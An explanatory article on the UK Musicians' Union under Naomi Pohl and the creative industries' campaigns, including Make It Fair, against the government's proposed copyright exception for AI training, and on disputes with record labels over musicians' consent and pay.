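# Naomi Pohl, Make It Fair and the UK creative industries' campaign on AI and copyright

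## What did the UK government propose, and who speaks for musicians?

Naomi Pohl is the General Secretary of the Musicians' Union (MU), the UK trade union for musicians. In December 2024 the UK government proposed to let companies train AI models on music, books, journalism and other copyright works without permission, unless the owner had opted out. Pohl opposed the plan, as did record labels, publishers, newspapers and other unions, who campaigned against it together, most visibly under the name Make It Fair. In March 2026 the government dropped the plan as its preferred option.

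The campaigners agreed that AI companies should have to ask permission before copying a song, but disagreed about who should give it. A record label can own a recording, but the MU's members are the musicians who performed on it. So the union and the labels opposed the government's plan together while arguing with each other about licences.

### What copyright controls when a company trains a model

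Copyright mainly lets its owner, the rightsholder, control who may copy a work, distribute it, perform it in public or put it online. It does not cover facts, methods or ideas, and anyone may learn from a song. If a company could train a model without making a copy, the rightsholder would have few grounds to object.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how copies are made at nearly every step of developing an AI model. First somebody assembles a dataset, often by crawling the web for billions of items. The developer downloads it, which creates a local copy of every work in it. Then the developer removes duplicates, converts the works into a standard numerical form and often compresses them, which may produce further temporary copies. A compressed version still counts as a copy in law if it keeps the original creative expression. Finally the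 developer runs the data through the model to adjust its weights (the model's internal numbers), and may copy works again while doing so. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who makes such copies in the UK needs a licence unless an exception covers them.

Whether the finished model still contains the works is a separate and harder question. Google told the government that generative models store "learned relationships" and are not databases. Other respondents dispute that, and in GEMA v OpenAI a Munich court held that song lyrics in a model's output were evidence that the model had memorised them. But a rightsholder can object to training without proving that the model contains their work, because the training process itself involves copying it.

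UK law has an exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns and trends. Introduced in 2014, it covers only non-commercial research. The researcher must already have lawful access to the works and must acknowledge the source where practicable. A second exception, for temporary copies, lets browsers cache pages and screens display them. Those copies must be transient or incidental and have no economic significance of their own. Some AI developers have cited both exceptions. The first seems unlikely to cover a company that sells a music generator, and the second looks like a stretch for a stored training dataset.

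A British songwriter's strong rights under UK law can be of little use when AI models are trained abroad, because the law that applies is that of the place where the copying happens. Large AI firms told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. There they rely on "fair use", a defence whose scope American courts were still working out in March 2026, with more than 70 copyright cases reportedly under way. The first UK judgment on copyright and AI training, in Getty Images v Stability AI, gave rightsholders only a little help. The court accepted that a model from abroad could in principle be an infringing copy, so importing it might break UK law, but it found no evidence that Stability's image model contained any of the relevant works. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

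### The four options

The December 2024 plan was the third attempt to settle the matter. After a consultation in 2021, the previous government decided to allow text and data mining for any commercial purpose with no opt-out, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). It announced that plan in 2022 and later dropped it. Talks between rightsholders and AI companies on a voluntary code of practice then failed.

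The new consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepted that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies. It also said that how the law applied to AI was disputed, and argued that this uncertainty hurt both sides because rightsholders struggled to get paid and leading developers trained their models elsewhere. It set out four options.

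| Option | What an AI company would have to do | What a rightsholder would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | Get a licence for copying in the UK, or argue that an existing exception applies | Find out about the copying, then negotiate or sue |
| 1. Require a licence in all cases | Get an express licence, even for a model from abroad that it offers in the UK | Agree terms or refuse |
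| 2. Broad TDM exception | Little or nothing | Accept the use, with no power to refuse or charge |
| 3. TDM exception with opt-out and transparency measures | Use only works it can lawfully access, get a licence for any work whose owner has opted out, and disclose its sources | Opt out, in machine-readable form for online works, and then license or refuse |

The government thought option 0 would only prolong the uncertainty. Option 1 offered creators a clear route to payment, but ministers expected it to make the UK less competitive than the EU and the US. They also worried that some of the most capable models would never reach British users, and doubted that AI firms would buy more licences. *UK government publishes consultation on copyright and AI*, from the law blog TechnoLlama, noted that option 2 was "pretty much the same" as the 2022 plan. It would have suited developers, but ministers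 conceded that it would leave rightsholders without control or payment and might be hard to reconcile with the UK's treaty obligations.

That left option 3, which the government preferred. It had three aims:

- Control: rightsholders should be able to license their work for AI use and seek payment for it.
- Access: developers should be able to train on large volumes of online material easily and lawfully.
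- Transparency: developers should be more open about the works they train on, how they obtain them and what their models generate.

The government modelled option 3 on a 2019 EU directive, which has a similar exception and opt-out. The UK version would let a company mine works for any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as it had lawful access to them. Lawful access covered anything available on the open internet as well as material behind a subscription. This would reverse the default in existing law by letting companies mine works they could lawfully access unless the owner objected, instead of requiring them to get permission first.

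To say no, the owner would have to opt out, which the consultation called making a "rights reservation". Ministers gave the example of a news publisher that routinely reserves its rights and then sells licences to AI companies. The UK Government acknowledged that the tools for doing this were poor. The most widely used is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what automated crawlers should leave alone. It works for whole sites, so it cannot single out an individual song, and it does not let an owner allow a search engine while refusing a generative AI company. Owners can also attach a notice to the file of the work itself or use a registry such as Spawning's "Do Not Train" list, but developers were under no obligation to adopt any of these systems. The consultation also left open what a developer should do when an owner had reserved rights in one copy of a song but other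 copies online carried no notice.

Ministers promised not to introduce the exception without measures to improve transparency and make opting out easier. This was a safeguard, but it also meant they were asking people to judge a scheme whose central mechanism did not yet exist in a usable form. Many in the creative industries thought the opt-out was impractical.

### Who owns a recording

"Control for rightsholders" often does not mean control for musicians, because a recorded song carries several sets of rights and the people who made it may have signed most of them away.

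Suppose two friends write a song, one the tune and the other the words. A singer records it for a label, which hires a session drummer. The tune is a musical work and the lyrics are a literary work, each with its own copyright. The recording has a separate copyright, which initially belongs to its producer in the legal sense, typically the label that arranged and paid for it. The singer and the drummer have rights in their performances. Owning the recording does not give the label control of the song, so it has no claim over another band's recording of it. An AI company that downloads the original track copies the song, the recording and the performances at once.

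Each of these rights can be transferred by contract. Songwriters commonly assign or license theirs to a music publisher, and performers commonly transfer theirs to their label. Authors and performers also have moral rights, including the right to be credited and the right to object to derogatory treatment of their work. They cannot sell their moral rights, but a contract can require a waiver.

The government acknowledged that the party deciding whether to opt out would often be the company holding the rights, not the creator or performer. It said creators could bargain over AI use in their contracts, but it also reported complaints that they often cannot, because the AI terms are vague or bundled with everything else. It asked respondents whether current licensing practice met the needs of creators and performers. Under option 3, the exception would not apply to a work if any of its rightsholders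 had reserved their rights in an accepted format. This might have helped a songwriter who had kept her copyright, because she could have blocked unlicensed mining of a track even if the label had done nothing, but not one who had assigned all her rights to a publisher.

An opt-out would also not have given musicians a say once a label decided to sell a licence. In *Andy Burnham 'gets it' on challenges facing musicians* (Jarvis, 2026), Pohl said that most artists signed their contracts before generative AI existed, and that those contracts set no royalty rate for AI training. She added that session musicians get nothing from the deals that labels now make with AI developers. This is her account, and the terms of the deals are mostly secret, but the general point about old contracts is difficult to dispute, because nobody was negotiating over AI training when they were signed.

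### Pohl, the union and its alliances

Pohl was elected General Secretary in March 2022, the first woman elected to the post since the union was founded in 1893. The General Secretary holds the most senior post in the MU and runs the union's affairs with an elected Executive Committee (MacMillan, 2022, *Naomi Pohl becomes the first woman to be elected General Secretary*). Pohl had worked for the union since 2009. Her profile at the TUC, the federation to which most British unions belong, lists work for musicians, songwriters and composers in television and film, recorded music, education, orchestras and theatre. It also mentions her leadership of Safespace, the union's service on sexual harassment in the music industry, and a campaign for better streaming royalties.

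On 26 November 2026, The Stage's *Naomi Pohl re-elected as Musicians' Union general secretary* reported that Pohl had won a second five-year term, which begins in March 2027. The union has grown from just over 32,000 members at her first election to about 35,000 in 2024 and more than 36,000 by January 2026. It is separate from the Independent Society of Musicians, a UK professional body, and the American Federation of Musicians.

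The MU rarely lobbies alone, and its allies depend on the subject. When the whole commercial music business wants the same thing, the MU can work through UK Music, the industry's umbrella body. UK Music named ten members in evidence to Parliament. The BPI, whose members include the major labels, and the Association of Independent Music represent record labels. The Music Publishers Association represents publishers. PPL collects royalties for labels and performers, and PRS for Music collects them for songwriters, composers and publishers. The other five, including the MU, represent people who make music or their managers. According to The Creative Industries, a website that profiles the sector, UK Music also runs the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Music, so it has regular contact with sympathetic MPs and peers.

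Those same five bodies also make up the Council of Music Makers (CMM): the MU, The Ivors Academy (songwriters and composers), the Featured Artists Coalition (artists who release music under their own names), the Music Producers Guild (studio producers) and the Music Managers Forum (artists' managers). The CMM, which has no labels or publishers as members, campaigns for legal protection for creative talent and states on its website, "Without music and someone to perform it, there is no music business." The five had already worked together on streaming, in government-led projects that followed a parliamentary inquiry into how the money is divided, according to the CMM's *Useful Links* page. So by the time AI licences arrived, music-makers (performers, songwriters, composers and producers, whether or not they own any copyright) had a separate organisation through which to disagree with the companies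 represented alongside them in UK Music.

The Creators' Rights Alliance (CRA) links the MU with groups outside music. It brings together unions, trade associations and other groups for authors, illustrators, photographers, translators, performers, journalists and musicians. In evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the CRA said it had 19 member organisations with more than 400,000 creators between them. By August 2024 it put the figure at over 500,000, in a statement opposing the use of creators' work to train or run AI models unless the creators had specifically agreed to a licence.

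## What does Naomi Pohl want from AI companies and record labels?

In September 2024, three months before the government published its plan, Pohl spoke about AI at the Labour Party's annual conference in support of a motion that delegates later passed. She accepted that AI could bring "extraordinary benefits" to society, including the creative industries, according to Complete Music Update's *Musicians face “David and Goliath” battle with AI companies* (2024). But she said musicians were once again in a "David and Goliath battle", with "big tech and major international corporations" disregarding their rights and livelihoods. Her criticism was aimed at the major record labels as well as AI companies.

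The union's three main demands at the conference were that no one should train a model on musicians' work without their explicit consent, that AI-generated content should carry a clear label, and that performers and creators should get a fair share of the revenue from AI music. The demand for consent, usually called creator consent, goes further than asking AI companies to get a licence, because it would apply even where a label or publisher owns the copyright.

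Pohl complained that tech firms were using members' work without permission and that their models could produce endless new tracks, which were already "gobbling up opportunities for our members to make a living". A licence fee addresses the unpaid copying but does much less for a composer who loses a commission to a music generator. That may be why the union wants a share of the income from AI music as well as a fee for training.

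She covered more practical matters in the National Music Council's *Voices on Generative AI*, a set of undated filmed interviews. She spoke about the need to keep records of what goes into generative AI systems and to preserve metadata (the information in a file that identifies who made it) so that creators get credit and payment. She also called for labelling, consent, transparency, and ways to distribute the money within both the music industry and the tech sector. The other demands depend on record keeping, because a musician can't object to the use of her recording if nobody wrote down that it was in the dataset.

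Streaming seems to be a major reason for Pohl's distrust of the labels. In April 2025, players from more than 20 orchestras signed an MU letter on streaming royalties. Gramophone's *UK orchestral musicians unite to demand streaming royalties reform* (2025) quoted Pohl as saying that platforms pay around 70% of their revenue to rightsholders, but orchestral and session players "receive nothing at all". By 2026 she was saying the same about session musicians and AI deals.

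### The union's objections to the opt-out

The union as a body set out detailed objections to option 3 in a statement of 24 January 2025. The UK government had argued that letting rightsholders reserve their rights, together with transparency rules, would give them more control and help them strike licensing deals. Law360's *Music Union Warns Gov't Over AI Copyright Exception* (2025) reported several reasons why the union doubted this.

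The union said it was unclear who would be able to reserve rights. Ministers had a partial answer, since a reservation by any one rightsholder would have taken a track out of the exception. But a musician first has to know that she is a rightsholder, a difficulty the government recognised in the consultation, as the law firm Reed Smith noted. A session player who signed a form in a studio fifteen years ago may not know which rights she kept. Legislation could probably have fixed part of this problem by stating that performers may reserve their rights too.

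Musicians may struggle to flag their work reliably. A composer can block AI crawlers from her own website, but the block has no effect on somebody else's YouTube video that contains her music. Music Business Worldwide's *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable* used this example and added that a notice in the file itself is little better, because platforms often strip out metadata automatically. An academic *Response to the Intellectual Property Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported finding no proven technical solution anywhere in the world. The union also pointed out that large companies have the resources to tag works and negotiate licences, while sole traders may not.

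The better tools ministers had promised might have helped eventually. Audio fingerprinting, for instance, recognises a recording from its sound, without needing a tag. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) called systems that combine fingerprinting, watermarking and signed metadata "particularly promising". The committee opposed the opt-out but thought that any lasting licensing system would need good reservation tools. So the union has an interest in these tools even if it never accepts the exception.

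An opt-out would also come too late for music that companies had already copied. The union wanted it to apply retrospectively, with payment for works already scraped. It compared the government's proposal to standing on your driveway "negotiating with a burglar" over the belongings he has just loaded into his van. The analogy describes the bargaining position well, because a licence is worth most before the buyer has the goods. But it assumes that the copying was unlawful, which AI companies dispute, and a songwriter still has her song after it is copied. The government's case for control was mostly about future training, and even there it had not settled the penalty. The Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* asked what the legal consequences should be if a developer ignored a reservation. For past training, the Lords committee concluded that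 the courts may be the only viable way to recover damages.

The union also wanted musicians to be able to stop the continuing use of scraped works, and predicted that tech firms would call removal too difficult and too expensive. The firms would have a point, because a trained model usually has no separate copy of a song to delete, and the surest way to remove the song's influence is to train the model again without it. A rights reservation might have kept a song out of the next model. That would have helped somewhat, since companies replace their models often, but it would not have stopped a developer from selling the old one.

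Finally, the union questioned whether AI companies needed an exception. Using private medical data might lead to cures for diseases, it said, but nobody had shown a comparable benefit from AI-generated music. This is a reasonable objection to music generators, but a weaker one to option 3 as a whole, which covered every kind of AI. It might equally support an exception that left music out.

### Old contracts and new uses

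The union's dispute with the labels arises when an AI company does ask for permission. Pohl told the Labour conference that the major labels can't treat "rights-grab contracts signed before AI music existed" as musicians' consent.

Whether they can depends on the contract. A musician who transferred all her rights for every present and future use may well have included AI training without knowing it, while narrower wording might leave the matter open. Labels have applied old terms to new technology before. In its *Creator Remuneration Working Group Outcome* (2025), the Council of Music Makers complained that labels had unilaterally applied royalty rates from the era of physical records to digital income. A label might cite that as normal practice, but the union sees it as a mistake to avoid repeating.

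Suppose a principal violinist plays at an orchestral recording session in London for a flat fee. Under an agreement between the BPI and the MU, the minimum for her session rose from £92.96 to £106.90, according to the BBC's *Record labels agree to boost 'insulting' musicians' pay*. The BPI dates the new rates from 1 January 2026. She gets royalties when radio or television plays the recording, but none when people stream it. The label then licenses the recording to an AI company, which copies it in the UK. Leaving aside the composition, which needs its own permission, the outcomes would be roughly these:

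| Rules | Who must agree | Who gets money from the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Option 3, if nobody has opted out | Nobody | Nobody |
| Option 3, if the label has opted out and then sells a licence | The label, and perhaps the violinist if she kept her rights and reserved them | The label, which owes her a share only if her contract provides for one |
| Existing law | The label, and the violinist unless she has already transferred her rights or agreed to the use | The label, which owes her a share only if her contract provides for one |
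| The MU's proposal | The label and the violinist | The label and the violinist |

The main dispute is about existing law. The CMM said in July 2025 that the higher session fees do not give labels "the right to grant the consent of session musicians" for AI training. This is the council's reading of the law, and labels that have signed AI deals evidently disagree. The council also said that unless copyright law changes, session musicians would get no royalties from AI training if the major labels license tech firms directly.

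So defeating option 3 would not be enough to get the violinist paid. It would stop an AI company from using her recording for free, but once her label sells a licence, she could end up with the same £106.90 with or without option 3.

### The five fundamentals and the labels' reply

Music-makers were demanding creator consent well before Pohl's speech. On 20 September 2023 the CMM published the Council of Music Makers' *Five fundamentals for music and AI*:

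1. Rightsholders and AI companies must secure each music-maker's explicit consent before training a model on their music, and cannot infer it.
2. Publicity, personality and personal data rights belong to individual music-makers, and nobody may exploit them without explicit consent.
3. Music-makers who give permission must share fairly in the rewards, including income from music that the models generate.
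4. Companies developing licences must consult music-makers and agree with them how to divide the revenue.
5. AI-generated works must carry clear labels. AI companies must keep complete records of their training data and make them available, and rightsholders must be open about their deals and the works included.

The BPI's chief executive, Jo Twist, replied the next day. She said that labels were exploring the technology and that "safeguarding human artistry and the interests of creators is front and centre". She did not say whether labels would ask each musician for consent. Some music companies had promised or implied that they would, according to Complete Music Update's *BPI boss responds to the five AI fundamentals* (2023), but many labels said it was still early days and the commercial opportunities were unclear.

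By late 2025 that excuse was weaker. On 29 October, Universal Music Group settled its copyright claims against Udio, a music generator, and licensed recordings and songs for Udio's new subscription service. The next day Universal announced an alliance with another AI company, Stability AI. Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* noted that Universal's artists and songwriters could expect some income from the Udio licences.

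*Action Required*, from the Council of Music Makers (CMM), called on the industry to give firmer guarantees of "consent, control and compensation". Consent would have to be opt-in, which is what the labels themselves were demanding from AI companies. Control would cover both training and the music that a model generates. Compensation would come from all AI income, including lump sums, company shares and legal settlements. A label can receive a settlement that isn't tied to any particular recording, and an ordinary royalty clause may give musicians no claim on it. The CMM sent the major labels questions about AI licensing in July 2023, and more than two years later it told Complete Music Update that the questions "remain unanswered".

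### How would anyone collect all these consents?

Neither Twist's statement nor the record industry's later replies gave a reason for not asking every musician, but an obvious one is the amount of work it would take. A single orchestral track may have dozens of players, some of them dead or impossible to find. If each had a veto, one refusal would keep the whole recording out of the deal.

AI companies already complain about having too many people to ask for permission. Microsoft told the Lords committee that high-performing models train on the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles, and that the rightsholders are often hard to identify. The trade body techUK said that one-to-one deals between big developers and big publishers are "not scalable" and leave out smaller firms on both sides. These complaints were about finding rightsholders, and asking every performer as well would multiply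 the work.

The difficulty is real but easy to exaggerate. A label has contracts with its main artists and knows how to reach them. The royalty collector PPL already pays session players for broadcasts, so it must know who played on many recordings. Many musicians might also consent. In a survey by the visual artists' rights body DACS, 84% of respondents said they would license their work for AI training if paid, though musicians may feel differently. The harder problem is what to do when a player refuses or never replies. The CMM's five fundamentals and its 2025 demand include no rule for this.

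### The dispute in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA) published an open letter from 31 organisations representing artists, songwriters and managers. The organisations said major labels and publishers were writing to people with existing contracts to tell them they would be opted in to AI uses by default. If so, the labels can contact at least some of the people whose consent they aren't seeking.

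The MU seems to have joined the signatories later, since it appears in the list on EMMA's own page, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, but not in the one Music Business Worldwide printed on the day. The Featured Artists Coalition, The Ivors Academy and the Music Managers Forum, three of the MU's partners in the CMM, signed from the start. The letter came shortly after the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in a similar dispute over session players' share of AI deals.

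The signatories asked companies to promise no default opt-ins, no forced AI clauses, and no use of artists' work or likeness without meaningful consent, fair pay and full transparency. They objected to forced clauses because, they said, labels were now making AI rights a standard condition of new contracts, a change since Pohl's speech. Billboard had reported in April that clauses allowing AI training were appearing in record contracts, particularly in Germany and France. Pohl's argument about contracts that predate AI music doesn't help musicians who sign these new ones, because they have agreed in writing. The question for them is whether they had any real choice.

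The IFPI, which represents the global recorded music industry, replied that music companies were "leading the fight" to protect artists and songwriters. Its spokesperson said that members had sued infringers, pushed for legislation and developed licences that return revenue to artists and songwriters. Labels have borne much of the cost of fighting AI companies in court, and without those lawsuits there might be less licensing money. But the IFPI did not say whether its members would ask musicians before licensing their work. Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) reported that the major labels had promised to get artists' consent for voice clones and songwriters' consent for AI remixes, but were not seeking general consent for training.

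That distinction has some logic. A voice clone imitates one identifiable person, who is easy to ask and has an obvious reason to care, while a training dataset may contain millions of recordings. But the distinction leaves out the session violinist almost entirely, since few people are likely to want a clone of her. Annabella Coldrick, chief executive of the Music Managers Forum, pointed out that managers and musicians had backed the labels in demanding consent from AI companies, and were now asking the labels for "the same courtesy". "These rights are not yours to sell," she said.

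### Payment without a veto

The Lords committee had considered in March 2026 how licensing money might reach individuals. Several witnesses from outside music described problems like the violinist's. The Society of Authors said that some authors had been included in AI licensing deals without being told who had used their work or how. It argued that AI training rights are new rights that belong to authors, and that publishers should take only a share like an agent's commission. Its argument about new rights is close to Pohl's view of old record contracts. Directors UK and the British Equity Collecting Society, which represent directors and audiovisual performers, said that their members often have to assign all their exclusive rights to a producer, so they are unlikely to benefit directly when the producer sells an AI licence.

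Those two bodies proposed a right to equitable remuneration that individual creators and performers could not sign away. AI developers would owe them money, which a collecting society would gather and distribute. The committee told the government to make sure that value reaches individuals, and suggested exploring such a right for training and, where appropriate, for model outputs.

Under this scheme the violinist could receive a payment whatever she had signed at the studio, and nobody would have to find her before the deal went ahead. The collecting society would still need to know which recordings the developer had used, so the record keeping Pohl wants would be essential. The CMM already wants a similar scheme for streaming, in which a fund run by PPL would pay all performers directly. But the right would cover only payment, so it would not let the violinist refuse to have her recordings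 used to train a music generator.

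## How did unions, labels and publishers campaign together?

Unions, labels and publishers built their shared campaigns around the point they agreed on, that AI companies should need a licence. Three campaigns had many of the same supporters, but different people ran them and they worked in different ways:

| | Statement on AI Training | Creative Rights in AI Coalition | Make It Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
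| Launch | 22 October 2024 | 16 December 2024 | 25 February 2025 |
| Organiser | Ed Newton-Rex, a composer | Rightsholders' and creators' bodies jointly | Mainly the News Media Association, which represents newspapers |
| Supporters | Nearly 50,000 signatories by 2025 | 41 organisations at launch, over 70 a year later | Almost every national daily newspaper, plus music and publishing bodies |
| Demand | No AI training without a licence | Keep copyright law, enforce it, and make developers disclose what they use | Much the same as the coalition's |
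| Method | An open petition | A shared policy text, a poll and lobbying | Identical newspaper covers and emails to MPs |

### The Statement on AI Training

Newton-Rex resigned as vice president of audio at Stability AI in 2023 because he disagreed with the company's view that training on copyright works without permission was fair use. He set up Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that get permission. He argued that AI companies need people, computing power and data, but spend vast sums on the first two and expect to get the data for free, according to Complete Music Update's *1000+ music creators back statement calling unlicensed AI training “major, unjust threat”* (2024).

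In his one-sentence statement, he argues that unlicensed training of generative AI "must not be permitted" because it poses "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works".

The number of signatories grew quickly. IFPI (2024) counted over 10,500 initial signatories on 22 October, and by the next day there were more than 15,000, including over 1,000 music creators. Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* soon reported over 25,000, and NISO's *On the Topic of Training Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted 28,542 in October. The BPI (2024) gives over 32,000 on a page that has the launch date but must have been updated since. In 2025 the total was nearly 50,000, according to Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*. Anyone could sign online, so we can't tell from these totals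 what share of creators agreed. But the signatories included Thom Yorke, Kazuo Ishiguro and Julianne Moore, so the objection clearly went beyond companies with catalogues to license.

The statement doesn't specify who should grant the licence, so a record label could sign it comfortably, because the label's own deal with an AI company would meet the demand. UK Music's chief executive, Tom Kiehl, signed on its behalf, and the BPI and the Association of Independent Music also backed the statement.

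The MU's support came through the CMM, its alliance with four other music-makers' bodies. Record of the Day's *Thousands of creatives in AI warning* printed the CMM's response, which "wholeheartedly endorses" the statement. Neither Record of the Day nor Complete Music Update mentions a separate signature from the union or Pohl, so it is unclear whether either signed directly. The CMM also used its endorsement to press the labels, saying that "the people behind the music are the music-makers" and that rightsholders must get music-makers' explicit consent before making a deal with an AI company.

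### The Creative Rights in AI Coalition

The Creative Rights In AI Coalition launched the day before the government published its consultation. Moore (2024) listed 41 members in *Creative Rights In AI Coalition call on UK government to protect copyright*. They included the publishers of the Guardian, the Telegraph and the Daily Mail, the picture agency Getty Images, the Motion Picture Association, the Society of Authors, the BPI, PRS for Music and the parenting site Mumsnet.

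All of them supported the Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Principles and Statement*, which sets out three principles:

1. Copyright owners have exclusive rights over their works, including control over licences. A licensing market can benefit both sides, but only if AI developers respect copyright and there are ways to hold them to it.
2. Owners need to know whether and how developers collect and use their works, so that they can enforce their rights.
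3. Licensing will help the creative industries grow, and will give AI developers the supply of human-made work that they depend on.

The first principle refers to "intellectual property owners", and the statement that follows calls for AI firms to agree licences with "rights holders". The statement warns that investment in new work will fall unless creators have proper control and payment, but it doesn't explain how a label's licence fee would reach musicians. An AI company could satisfy all three principles by making a deal with Universal without contacting any musicians. The principles don't rule out asking musicians either, so the BPI and the CRA could both support them.

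Two days later the Council Of Music Makers (2024) responded to the government's plan in language much like the coalition's. It too wanted a "dynamic licensing market", as the only way for both sectors to "flourish and grow". It also made its usual demand for music-makers' explicit consent. The CMM had probably read the coalition's text and decided to add this demand because it was missing.

The coalition also argued that tech firms should pay for creative work just as they pay for the electricity in their data centres. The comparison is catchy but loose, because a power station has to generate more electricity for each new customer, while training a model on a song doesn't use the song up. The coalition's point about investment is stronger, because people have less reason to fund new recordings if AI companies can use them for free to make competing ones.

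A YouGov poll of 2,149 adults in Great Britain accompanied the launch. It was conducted online on 7 and 8 November 2024 and weighted to represent the adult population. According to AOP's *Creative Rights In AI Coalition Calls On Government To Protect Copyright* (2024), 72% said AI companies should have to pay royalties to the creators of text, audio or video used in training, and 80% said they should have to publish all the information they trained on. The release describes the poll as "from Reset Tech and YouGov", which suggests that Reset Tech, a group that campaigns on the harms of technology platforms, commissioned it.

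The poll shows that the public liked the idea of payment and disclosure. It is weaker evidence about option 3, because the fieldwork took place before ministers published the plan, and the reported questions don't mention an opt-out or any cost to the AI industry. The royalty question was about paying creators, so the public was arguably closer to the MU than to the coalition, whose principles would let all the money go to the copyright owner.

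By December 2025 the Creative Rights in AI Coalition had over 70 members, some of them AI businesses. Its *written evidence (AIC0001)* to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for AI developers to be required to disclose how they scrape works and which specific works they train on. EU rules require only a summary of the main datasets and a description of the scraping, and a songwriter couldn't learn from these whether her song was included. The coalition thought this disclosure would need primary legislation, because AI firms have strong incentives to stay out of a voluntary scheme. That seems right, since a full list of works would identify possible claimants.

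### Make It Fair

On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, newspapers that rarely agree ran the same cover. It said the government wanted to favour "big tech platforms" and let them use British creative content "without our permission or payment", according to the text reproduced in the News Media Association's *Make It Fair*. Regional dailies and news websites joined in, and weekly papers followed over the next week. *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition to AI* (Maher, 2025) reports that the Financial Times and the Racing Post were among the few papers that kept their own front pages. The FT did belong to the coalition, though, and its policy chief had told Parliament that the plan would be "a huge mistake".

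Accounts of who ran the campaign differ. Meadows (2025), in *Society backs news publishers amid united action on AI*, says the News Media Association (NMA) organised it. But the PPA, the magazine publishers' trade body, credits the coalition in *Creative Rights in AI Coalition launches ‘Make it Fair’ initiative* (2025), as does Pan Macmillan in *The ‘Make it Fair’ campaign*. Both accounts may be partly right, because the NMA was a member of the coalition. The QR code on the covers led to the NMA's website, which suggests the NMA ran the newspaper side. The coalition published its own text under the same slogan and supplied an email tool.

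Campaigners asked people to write to their MPs. According to PPL's *Email your MP to safeguard creative rights in AI*, users of the coalition's tool entered their postcode and got a draft email to their local MP. The draft asked the MP to support policies that would give creative workers full control over their work, let them know when AI firms had used it, and pay them fairly. According to Moore's *Make It Fair* (2025), PRS for Music helped build the template, and the Music Publishers Association encouraged its members to write too.

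The cover text did not mention that owners could opt out, so a commuter who read nothing else might have thought the government planned to give owners no say at all. The NMA's longer message explained that tech companies could use creators' work unless they specifically said "no", and many editorials attacked the opt-out directly. The Sun compared it to leaving a note asking the Hatton Garden heist gang not to take the gold. The Times distinguished more carefully between scraping data to help the NHS and ingesting Sting's back catalogue, much as the MU had in January with its example of medical research.

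Newspapers were also campaigning for their own income while reporting on the policy. They were open about this, with the words "our permission" on the front page, but they could print for themselves a kind of publicity that few industries can even buy.

None of these accounts names the MU among the organisers, and neither do accounts of two later events in May. UK Music's *Creative Industries and Politicians Join Forces at Parliament* (2025) describes a rally on 7 May at which musicians, including the violinist Braimah Kanneh-Mason, gathered with placards opposite Parliament. Six days later, the NMA, the British Copyright Council and the Alliance for IP hosted a reception for MPs and peers in support of Make It Fair, according to the British Copyright Council's *BCC Make it Fair campaign rally of Parliament*. MU members or staff may have attended either event.

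### The silent album

*Is This What We Want?* came out on the same day as the newspaper covers, and news reports often mentioned the two together, but Newton-Rex organised the album separately. It has twelve recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, and more than 1,000 artists, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox, share the writing credits. The track titles spell out "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". Profits go to the charity Help Musicians, as Richards reported in *1,000 artists including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn join silent AI protest*.

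There is direct evidence that the newspapers and the musicians coordinated. Maher reported that they had planned their campaigns together, and the NMA's press release for Make It Fair included a statement from Newton-Rex that ended by telling the government to "change course and make it fair".

In the New Statesman article *Silent protest is falling on deaf ears*, MacNeill (2025) agreed with the album's message but thought silence was a poor way to deliver it. He wanted an anti-AI anthem, because a recording of an empty room doesn't show what human musicians can do that a machine can't. He also objected that the album was on Spotify, which had invested in AI, and that the credited artists included Sony executives although Sony had been involved in releasing an AI dance track.

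The album made little money at first. MacNeill found that its most popular track had 15,028 plays on Spotify after nine days, worth about £25. Even if all twelve tracks had done as well, the total would have been around £305. But he conceded that the famous names had got people talking, which was surely the main purpose. The day after the release, the American business magazine Fortune reported on the album and the covers in *U.K. lawmakers back artists’ protest against government plans to allow AI copyright* (Meyer, 2025).

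### How the Musicians' Union took part

The MU is not on the coalition's launch list, but UK Music and the CRA are, and the MU is a member of both. The Independent Society of Musicians joined in its own name, so the coalition was open to musicians' bodies. It is unclear whether the MU joined later, because the coalition's evidence of December 2025 gives the number of members without naming them. UK Music's membership of the coalition doesn't show that the MU helped write the principles or that Pohl approved them.

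UK Music gave the union a regular way to talk to the companies that pay its members. Pohl also met the companies directly in a government working group on musicians' pay. *Creator Remuneration Working Group Membership* (2024) lists her alongside executives from Universal, Sony Music Publishing, Spotify and YouTube. That group dealt with streaming, so it isn't evidence of a joint campaign on AI.

The Creators' Rights Alliance (CRA) connected the MU to other unions and creators' groups. On 7 August 2024, four months before the coalition's launch, the CRA sent AI companies a letter whose signatories included the MU, the actors' union Equity, the National Union of Journalists and the Society of Authors. The recipients included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and OpenAI, according to Complete Music Update's *Creator groups call out copyright infringement in AI sector* (2024).

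The letter made seven requests. Developers should disclose the works they had used, make detailed requests for any they wanted to use in future, and pay for past and future uses. They should credit creators, remove works they had used without permission, and accept that some people would refuse. An AI company licensing a whole catalogue from a rightsholder should also ask for assurances that the creators had specifically consented.

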